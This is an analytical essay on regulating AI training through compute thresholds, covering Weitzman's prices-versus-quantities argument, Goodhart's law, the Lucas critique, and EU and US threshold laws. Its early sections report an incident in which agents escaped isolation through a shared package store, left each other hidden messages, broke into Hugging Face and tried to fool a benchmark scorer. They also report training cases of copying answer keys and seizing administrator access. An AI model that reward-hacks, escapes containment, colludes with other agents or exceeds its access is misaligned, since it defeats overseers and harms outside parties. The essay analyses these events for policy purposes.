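Two laboratories might start from identical copies of a pre-trained model, with the same budget for reinforcement learning. Each would give its copy programming tasks and generate 16 attempts at every task, as Xiaomi did. The length of the attempts, the chips, the electricity and the total FLOP would be the same in both laboratories.

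The first laboratory has checked that every task can be done. Its grader examines how the model reached the answer and gives zero to any attempt that uses anything other than the permitted tools.

In the second laboratory, a fifth of the tasks are impossible because of missing files or broken tools, and the grader checks only the final answer. On one of these tasks, 15 honest attempts fail, and in the sixteenth the model copies the answer key from a folder it was not supposed to open. This attempt scores one and the others score zero, so the update makes the model more likely to look for answer keys. In the first laboratory, the same attempt would have scored zero, so the update would not have favored it.

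After thousands of updates, the first model might report that it cannot finish a task, while the second searches the computer for a way around it. An inspector who measured every operation would find no difference between the two training runs. A cap on compute could have shortened both runs, giving the models fewer chances to learn these habits, but it could not have required the second laboratory to repair its tasks.

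### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, the company was measuring the models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They found a way out through a shared store of software packages, which they also used to leave each other messages.

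Two people from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

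The case resembles the two laboratories in one respect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model behind most of the activity as an internal research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. METR found that the research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and Sol about 5%.

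These percentages are shares of the agents that took part, so they can't show that training made the difference, even if size did not. A fair comparison would also require knowing how many of each model's agents had the opportunity to take part. If OpenAI had launched 19 research-model agents for every Sol agent, the same split would have appeared without any difference in behaviour. "Scale" is also ambiguous, since it could mean parameters or training compute.

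OpenAI's review of its own training runs is better evidence. OpenAI reread the agents' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied the library and received a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that couldn't do this, so it gave itself administrator access to the machine. In both cases, the reward made similar conduct more likely.

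Agents also probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the training runs. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, increased sharply. OpenAI believes this habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. The research model had also trained when agents were already using the package store to exchange messages and reach the internet.

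These are training dynamics in the narrow sense, and they fit the second imaginary laboratory closely. A rising curve alone would not settle the matter, because cumulative compute and the model's capability both increase during a run. The rewarded examples are stronger evidence because they show how the habit could have formed. However, there is no second run with the same compute and repaired tasks for comparison, and no independent party has confirmed OpenAI's account. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained the research model.

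The test conditions also affected the agents' behavior. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR likewise found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, an effect of inference compute, which a limit on training does not cover. When OpenAI later ran these tests with the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, without further training.

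The evidence therefore suggests that training environments and test conditions together led the agents to cheat. It doesn't show that scale contributed to this inclination, but it doesn't rule that out. Both models were highly capable. A much smaller model might have learned the same habit but been unable to find unknown flaws in commercial software, so compute may have helped make the attack possible even though it does not explain why the agents attempted it.

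Most of OpenAI's planned remedies concern things that a count of operations doesn't measure. It intends to reward acceptable conduct more consistently, reduce the weaknesses in graders that models can exploit, and monitor agents' reasoning during reinforcement learning. It also plans to set levels of misbehaviour at which staff will intervene in a run. Together, these measures would give the developer a target, a measurement and a means of correction for a model's behaviour during training, which is much closer to Ashby's thermostat than a limit on FLOP would be.

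### Sorting the variables

The table sorts training variables by how a compute rule affects them. "Directly" means that a rule can set a limit on the variable itself, whether or not anyone can measure and enforce that limit.

| Variable | Effect of a compute rule | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations in a run | Direct | A cap limits the total; a threshold attaches duties to it |
| Number, speed and location of chips | Direct | An access limit decides who may have them and where |
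| Model size and amount of data | Indirect | The budget limits their product, and the developer chooses the split |
| Duration | Indirect | It depends on both the total and the size of the cluster |
| Number of trial runs | Indirect | Experiments compete with the final run for chips |
| Number and length of reinforcement-learning attempts | Indirect | Each attempt uses compute, whatever it teaches |
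| Average loss | Indirect | More compute usually lowers it, by an amount that depends on method |
| Objective and reward signal | None | The developer can change what counts as success at little or no cost in compute |
| Content of the data and tasks | None | Different material can use the same number of operations |
| Order of learning | None | Rearranging the material leaves the total unchanged |

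"None" means that the rule doesn't set the variable, although a shortage of compute may still lead a developer to change it. One company with too few chips might remove poor-quality text and broken tasks to avoid wasting operations on them. Another might save money by replacing a careful grader with one that checks only the final answer. The two companies' models could behave very differently, even though both companies were responding to the same limit.

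## How regulating a technical process differs from regulating an economic one

Two companies that are short of chips can respond in opposite ways, whereas two identical training programs given the same data and the same number of operations produce nearly the same model, regardless of their owners' attitudes to the law.

A technical process responds to an input according to physical or mathematical regularities, whereas an economic process responds through people, who anticipate a rule and adjust to it. One test is whether announcing the rule a year in advance would change the response. A program that has to stop after 10²⁵ operations behaves the same with or without warning, but a company with a year's notice might stockpile chips, start its largest run early or move abroad.

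When a government restricts compute, it affects both a technical process and an economic one. A training run with less compute makes fewer or smaller updates, regardless of what anyone intends. Compute is also a traded good, so scarcity changes what companies buy, what they invent and where they build. These economic effects take much longer to develop.

### A tax or a cap

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) is the standard economic comparison between regulating an activity by fixing its quantity and regulating it by fixing its price. If the regulator knows everything, either works equally well, because for every cap there is a tax that leads to the same quantity. The choice matters only because the regulator has to act before it knows what compliance will cost.

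Weitzman's model concerns a good that has a cost C and a benefit B, so he treats air pollution as a shortage of clean air. For compute, the good is restraint, meaning the operations that developers forgo. Its cost is the value they lose, and its benefit is the harm that society avoids. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²,

where σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. The sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″. The regulator should fix the quantity if marginal benefit is steeper than marginal cost, and the price if it is flatter.

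An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose developers together use *q* units of training compute a year, where a unit is 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator believes that one more unit is worth (90 − 5*q*) million dollars to developers, after paying for the chips, and does 10*q* million dollars of harm to everyone else. Both amounts are $60 million at six units, so the regulator can cap compute at six units a year or tax it at $60 million a unit. The tax would nearly double the price of compute, since a unit costs about $70 million at the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used.

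The regulator turns out to have misjudged the developers, to whom an extra unit is actually worth 105 − 5*q*. They pay the tax as long as another unit is worth more than $60 million to them, so they use nine. Under the cap, they still use six. The table gives the results for this case and a second one, in which harm starts higher but rises slowly.

| | Harm rises steeply (10*q*) | Harm rises slowly (54 + *q*) |
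|---|---|---|
| Best amount, with hindsight | 7 units | 8.5 units |
| Amount under the cap | 6 units | 6 units |
| Amount under the tax | 9 units | 9 units |
| Loss compared with the best amount, under the cap | $7.5 million | $18.75 million |
| Loss compared with the best amount, under the tax | $30 million | $0.75 million |

The cap does better than the tax by $22.5 million when harm rises steeply, and the tax does better by $18 million when harm rises slowly. Weitzman's formula gives the same differences for an error of $15 million in either direction. The cap is the better control on compute by Ashby's test, even when harm rises slowly and the cap is the worse policy, because it holds the quantity at six while the tax lets it rise by half.

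Whether a cap or a tax suits AI better depends on how risk grows with compute. Weitzman's examples of benefits that change sharply around a threshold include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming and the minimum defence needed to neutralise an opponent's attack. If AI risk has a similar tipping point, and regulators know roughly where it lies, a cap is safer. A tax makes more sense if each extra unit of compute adds about the same risk.

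The example also assumes that errors about value and errors about harm are unrelated, which may be wrong for AI. Developers could want more compute than expected because models have become unexpectedly powerful, which might also make them more dangerous. If marginal harm were also $15 million higher than the regulator thought, the best amount would be six units in both cases and the cap would be exactly right. Weitzman finds that a positive correlation of this kind generally favours quantity limits.

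Caps are also easier to measure against than taxes, because a cap only requires knowing whether the total is above the limit, whereas a tax requires knowing the amount. The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error in estimates of training compute, and an error of that size could make the tax on one unit wrong by $18 million.

Taxes do better than quotas when there are many independent producers, since a single price leaves the activity to those who value it most. Frontier developers are few and use similar chips, so their costs tend to move together and this advantage is smaller. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable permits when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Compute could easily meet this condition, because ten companies that each train a model with one unit may pose a very different risk from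 one company that buys all ten permits and uses them in a single run.

Neither a tax nor a cap on computation accounts for changes in method. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the text that AI systems produce, objects to a tax on computing operations (FLOP) for this reason. If a company halves the operations it needs to produce 1,000 tokens, it pays half the tax, although the tokens displace as much economic value as before. The paper discusses the use of finished models, but the same weakness applies to training.

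### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, a longtime economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its better-known form, that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

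Goodhart (1992), in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, attributes the failures mainly to financial innovation. Deregulation and competition led banks to pay market interest on more kinds of deposit, and the speed at which money circulated changed a great deal. Statisticians could still count the money, but a given amount no longer implied the same amount of spending.

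Regulation does not change the arithmetic behind a training run's total compute, although developers may misreport the figure or dispute what belongs in it. Goodhart's law applies instead to the observed relation between compute and what models can do, and it matters only if three conditions hold: the government limits compute in order to limit something else, the limit burdens developers enough that they respond, and they can improve a model without using more operations. A threshold that only requires a short notification gives developers little reason to look for such improvements, while a cap may give them a strong one. The law would not apply if two countries agreed to hold equal amounts of computing power with no further aim.

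Targets may also change how officials behave. Goodhart observes that authorities like to show they have met their targets, and may go easy on people who manipulate the result. An agency could report that every training run was below its cap because it had been lenient about which operations to leave out of the count.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calculates how much damage this can do in a very simple model, where the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak, and high values of the measure still tend to go with high values of the goal. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, the two are negatively correlated among the highest values. A limit on compute can still work when many models are slightly more capable than their compute would suggest, but a few that are far more capable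 could defeat its purpose.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, raised a related objection to forecasting. People who understand a new policy make different decisions, but economists estimated from past data how companies and consumers behaved and assumed that they would behave the same way under the new policy.

Lucas's clearest example is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. If companies think the credit is permanent, they treat equipment as somewhat cheaper from now on. If they expect it to disappear next year, they hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15%. A credit of a given size then increases the stock of equipment companies want by an amount proportional to 0.29 if they expect it to be permanent, and to 1.99 if they expect credits to come often but never last, which is about 7 times as much. If they expect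 credits to be typically off for five years and on for one, the increase is about 4.5 times as large as for a permanent credit.

The Lucas critique applies to only some formulas about compute. The constants in the Chinchilla formula describe how one training method turns parameters and data into a lower loss, and a chip quota does not change them. A graph of how much compute developers have bought each year, however, summarises decisions they made while chips were getting cheaper and most developers could buy them freely. Anyone who extends that graph into a period of quotas makes the mistake Lucas described. The same is true of a graph of how quickly training methods have improved, to the extent that developers choose how hard to work on efficiency.

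Lucas adds in a footnote that some drift in such relationships comes from technology changing by itself, not from people adapting to policy. Developers were improving their training methods before any government limited their chips. A fall in the compute needed for some skill therefore shows Goodhart's law at work only if it is faster than it would have been without the rule.

### Technical controls or industrial policy

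The argument that compute rules are technical controls has four steps.

1. Training a model requires chips to carry out a large number of operations.
2. With a given architecture and training algorithm, fewer operations produce a less capable model.
3. Governments can keep people away from chips, which are physical objects that come from a few suppliers.
4. A government that limits a developer's chips therefore limits what its models can do, whatever the developer wants.

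Heim and Koessler defend the second step and infer that a developer cannot simply decide to use less compute and keep the same capabilities. They limit this claim to fixed algorithms, and they name gains in efficiency as a challenge for compute thresholds. The fourth step omits the condition that algorithms are fixed, so it follows only for a developer who cannot change its methods.

The opposing argument is that compute rules are industrial policy that works through price.

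1. A chip rule acts on a sale or a rental and leaves the buyer's software alone.
2. It makes compute scarcer and more expensive for the companies it covers.
3. Companies respond to an expensive input by using less of it and more of other things, such as better algorithms, other suppliers' chips or data centres in other countries.
4. What happens to AI therefore depends on how easily companies can substitute, and the rule mainly changes which companies and industries grow.

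Several writers on export controls expect this kind of substitution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites analysts who warn of "design-out", in which foreign buyers replace American parts, and "design-around", in which they develop products that do not need those parts. It also cites a Brookings Institution argument that chip controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists faster algorithmic progress and a move to Chinese chips as possible side effects of export controls, but only as questions for research.

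Better evidence that substitution matters comes from advocates of much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would prohibit research that makes AI training or chips more efficient. It argues that continued innovation could greatly reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and that a dangerous training run is much harder to prevent when it uses few chips. A limit on chips would not need this ban if developers could not change their methods.

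But the economic argument also goes too far. Its second step treats a quota as a kind of price increase, which assumes that a company can get more compute by paying more. A company can't do that if the government enforces the quota well. The fourth step depends on how much companies can substitute, which we can't infer from the fact that they can substitute to some extent.

### A chip quota on the first day and after a year

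A chip quota is a good test of both arguments. Suppose a company is about to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 A100s, and a new quota suddenly forbids it to run more than 5,000 chips. A quota on purchases alone would not affect this run, since the company already owns the chips it needs.

On the first day the training recipe is fixed, because the engineers have already chosen the architecture, data and optimiser. They can either let the run take twice as long or keep the deadline and use half the compute. Suppose they keep the deadline, stay with the 117 billion parameters that the Chinchilla formula recommended for the full budget, and halve the training data to about 7.2 trillion tokens. The formula then predicts a loss of 1.863 instead of 1.845. This calculation does not depend on anyone's plans or expectations. Weitzman describes the same rigidity in a factory system that runs short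 of a special kind of ball bearing, where other parts and machines stand idle because nothing else fits in the short run.

After a year the company may have a more efficient training recipe. Suppose its engineers would normally have made training 1.5 times as efficient over the year, but the pressure of the quota leads them to make it 1.8 times as efficient. Half the chips can then do 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times the work the full cluster did at the start of the year, so a critic might say that the quota has failed.

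The right comparison is with the same company a year later without a quota, which would have 1.5 times its original effective compute. Compared with that, the quota has cut the company's effective compute by 40%, down from 50% on the first day. Only the improvement in training efficiency from 1.5 to 1.8 times the original level is a response to the quota. To offset the quota completely, the engineers would have had to make training three times as efficient. If a rival outside the quota copies the new recipe, the rival gets 1.8 times as much effective compute from a full cluster, and the company again has half as much as the rival.

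These numbers are invented, and a larger response would change the answer. The size of the response depends partly on how long companies expect the quota to last, as in Lucas's example of the tax credit. A company that expects it to last a year might postpone its largest training run and keep its old training method. If it expects ten years of quotas, it has good reason to rewrite its software and help pay for a new chip supplier.

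Time also affects the choice between a tax and a cap. A developer that is locked into its recipe loses a lot from each missing unit of compute, so its marginal value curve is steep. With a slope of 50 instead of 5, the regulator's $15 million error in the earlier example would have moved compute under the tax by 0.3 units instead of 3. Weitzman makes this point generally about fixed capacity, where prices and quantities lead to almost the same output. Once developers have found substitutes, the curve is flatter and a tax is a poor way to hold compute at a chosen level. A cap still holds the number of operations, but each operation now contributes more to the model.

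The technical argument is correct about the first day and still partly correct after a year, because the company with fewer chips remains worse off. The economic argument explains why the effect shrinks, but it is no reason to think the effect disappears.

### Acting early or acting late

Companies adjust over time, and governments learn. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem this creates in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen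 the air pollution. Now the pollution is well known, but whole societies depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes much of the later difficulty to groups that have formed around a technology and want it to continue.

A government that caps training compute early has to set the limit before it knows which models are dangerous, and the cap may prevent useful ones. If the government waits for a disaster, developers will already have built their data centres and customers will rely on their products.

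Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and recommended "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that people who cite the dilemma often overlook his other suggestions, which include keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. Sastry and colleagues similarly propose that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control.

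The technical effects of a chip quota are easy to reverse, but the economic effects are not. If the government repeals the quota, the next training run can use the full cluster. But a foreign chip industry that grew up because of the quota would keep its factories and engineers, and its customers might see little reason to return to a supplier that had cut them off. A threshold that only triggers a reporting requirement is much easier to correct, because it gives companies less reason to reorganise and an agency can revise the number.

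Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad mistakes will be. He concludes that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. Training is a good example, since developers can forecast a large model's loss reasonably well from smaller runs. An industry's reaction to a new quota is far less certain.

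Lucas thought that governments could reduce the second kind of uncertainty by announcing clear rules and keeping to them, because outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when both understand it in the same way. This seems to conflict with Collingridge's advice to stay ready to change course. A government could partly satisfy both by publishing in advance what evidence would lead it to raise or lower a limit. Developers could then plan around a fixed rule even if the limit changed as knowledge improved.

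## Compute thresholds and reporting duties in law

The compute thresholds in European and American law impose duties on developers who conduct large training runs but do not forbid the runs. The influence this gives a government over training depends on when the duties begin, what they cover and what officials can do when a developer ignores them.

### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models will cause widespread damage to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it judges its capabilities or impact to be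 equivalent.

EU law requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). The second condition matters most for training because developers plan large runs and set aside chips well in advance, so they usually know the total compute before they start (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission therefore tells developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The first EU obligation can thus fall due before a run begins, although Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that threshold laws impose their obligations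 when a run is complete.

Suppose a company has 10,000 A100s running at 50% utilisation and plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which will take 89 days. If it finishes estimating the run's compute on the day training starts, it must notify the Commission by day 14, when 75 days of training remain. A second company with the same cluster plans a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which will take 67 days, and does not have to notify the Commission. On day 60 it decides to extend the run to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It must then notify the Commission by day 74, which is about when the run passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and about a week before it ends.

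The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. The developer can also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission advises it to include details such as actual or forecast benchmark results, the architecture and the training techniques. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of what the law requires of such models. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end if it agrees with the developer, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

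This procedure gives a developer some reason to disclose more than a compute figure. It may also become more useful as models advance, because the capability test compares a model with the most advanced ones, while the presumption uses a fixed compute threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2023 but be far behind in 2026.

Article 55 contains the main duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The Commission interprets the duty to assess and reduce risk as lasting for the model's whole life, starting with the large pre-training run. The risks include cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing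 AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The lower line at 10²³

The Commission uses a second figure to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its indicator is that a model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A working paper had suggested 10²² FLOP (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the small models it had used as examples were academic projects that the law should not cover.

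The Commission allows for models that exceed its indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP but are not general-purpose, such as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech. It also accepts that a model below the threshold could be general-purpose if it performed a wide enough range of tasks. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

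As a rule, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. Reinforcement learning could make them more common. In the small-scale experiments on dividing a compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning was up to 28% of the total, which is 39% of the pre-training compute. A company that applied this split to another developer's pre-trained model would exceed the one-third limit. At a 20% share, it would use 25% of the pre-training compute and stay below the limit.

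### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can evaluate models before release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover below €500 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, more than twice what a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost at 2024 prices.

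The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. According to Mondaq, none of the questions concerned how large a training run should be or whether it should continue.

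On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls recall the Act's most severe remedy and says the Commission had not previously raised it publicly over specific incidents. But a recall only removes a model from users outside the company. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, and withdrawing a product from the European market would not have stopped OpenAI from training or testing that model.

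### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first important American threshold, at 10²⁶ training operations. Developers had to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned work on models above that threshold, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

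The order also had a threshold for computing clusters, which Heim and Koessler distinguish from the one for training. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, housed in one data centre with fast internal connections, had to report its location and total power. About 101,000 H100s would reach that rate, and at full theoretical speed they could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. The duty depended on the cluster's capacity, so it applied even if the owner used the cluster only to serve customers.

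California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It covers developers that have trained a model above that figure, and those that have started training one and intend to pass it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. Illinois legislators were considering a bill with related aims in 2025, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

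| Law | Level | Trigger | Main duties | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator | Offering the model in the EU | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | Total training compute | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Notice within two weeks of knowing; other duties throughout the model's life | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
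| Executive Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological data | Training or planning to train | Reports on plans, security and tests | Before and during development; revoked January 2025 | None set in the order |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Acquiring or possessing the cluster | Report of location and capacity | Revoked January 2025 | None set in the order |
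| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; some duties also require revenue above $500 million | Training or starting to train | Safety framework, report on each release, incident reports | Since January 2026; incidents usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Developing a covered model | Safety framework, incident reports | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

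American legislators used compute to select models and revenue to exclude developers that might struggle with the paperwork. EU law relies on compute for both purposes, which is one reason the level of its threshold has been more disputed.

### What counts toward the total

A compute threshold needs a rule for which operations count toward it. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts operations used in activities intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. SB 53 similarly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

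Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, so that the number matches the published scaling laws. They suppose that the recital's broader count is meant to reflect how much later training can improve a model, and they cite estimates that these improvements can equal the effect of 5 to 20 times as much training compute. But counting the extra operations would not capture this gain. If fine-tuning takes 1% of pre-training compute, counting it raises the total only from 1.00 × 10²⁵ to 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations, even if the model improves as much as it would have with five times the compute.

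Whether to count reinforcement learning matters more now that developers spend heavily on it. At 2024 prices, Xiaomi's spending on it would buy about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would raise the larger model's total from roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵. If each dollar bought only half as many operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 9.5 × 10²⁴. This conversion is too rough to settle Xiaomi's legal position, but it shows that leaving out reinforcement learning can now decide whether a model is above the threshold.

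Regulators must also decide which reinforcement learning operations to count. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it uses a broader, cumulative count. This count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer discards the data, so on a natural reading it covers every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning. At Xiaomi, generating attempts took about as much compute as updating the weights, so the cumulative count could roughly double the compute counted for reinforcement learning. Neither count includes training a separate reward model to score the attempts.

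The guidelines are less clear about distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Because the count leaves out the large model's training, a company could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, distil it into a much smaller one and report only the compute used for the smaller one. Elsewhere in the guidelines, however, the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one of the reasons for this broad view. That passage might bring the small model back above the threshold, but it is hard to tell how it fits with the counting rule.

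### A filter or a gate

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter, because officials cannot examine every model in detail and cannot test a model before it exists. Training compute is easy to calculate, known in advance and broadly related to capability, and outsiders such as cloud providers could check it. Large training runs are expensive, so companies that cross a threshold can afford the cost of complying. In Heim and Koessler's account, the filter helps the government identify models that may be dangerous and makes their developers pay to find out whether they are.

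The filter will make mistakes. If the next step is an evaluation, a harmless model above the threshold only goes through some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is more serious, which is why the Commission's power to designate models matters. Bommasani and colleagues also consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that governments be able to replace the threshold's metric as well as change its value.

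There is also a case for this kind of rule when evidence is weak. When Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he argued that policy must rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent governments from ever obtaining it, since companies hold much of the relevant information and disclose it selectively. Their argument supports duties to report and test much more than it supports forbidding a training run because of its size.

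Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a compute threshold should not determine which projects may proceed. A figure such as 10²⁶ FLOP does not measure the likelihood or severity of harm. Other industries often set limits on risk itself. British nuclear regulators, for example, regard a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues would prefer to decide by risk, but consider current estimates for AI too unreliable. They therefore recommend using compute to choose which models to examine, and using the capabilities that evaluators find to decide whether a developer needs more safeguards before proceeding.

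Ansari adds that every existing threshold ignores inference compute. A developer might train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. This is an objection to treating low training compute as proof of safety. It applies to both filters and gates, but is weaker against a filter that officials can override.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that notification could develop into compulsory risk assessments before large runs, and eventually into licensing by a regulator, as with rocket launches. The regulator could then refuse permission for a run, which present law does not allow. Runs that broke the rules would have to stop. The compute threshold would still only select the runs to examine, so Belfield's plan is compatible with the advice of Koessler and colleagues.

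The right level for a threshold is also in dispute. Heim and Koessler argue that better algorithms could justify lowering thresholds over time, because they produce more capable models from the same compute. Thresholds could also be raised, they write, because cheaper computing brings smaller companies over the threshold and experience may show that models of a given size are harmless. The Commission can change the European figure without new legislation. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

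### Whether any of these laws stops or alters a run

All the model thresholds are based on total operations, but none of the laws sets a target for that total, which direct control of run size would require. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is no more a violation than one of 10²⁴. Officials can correct only a failure to perform the duties, and a fine for a missing notice doesn't change the size of the run.

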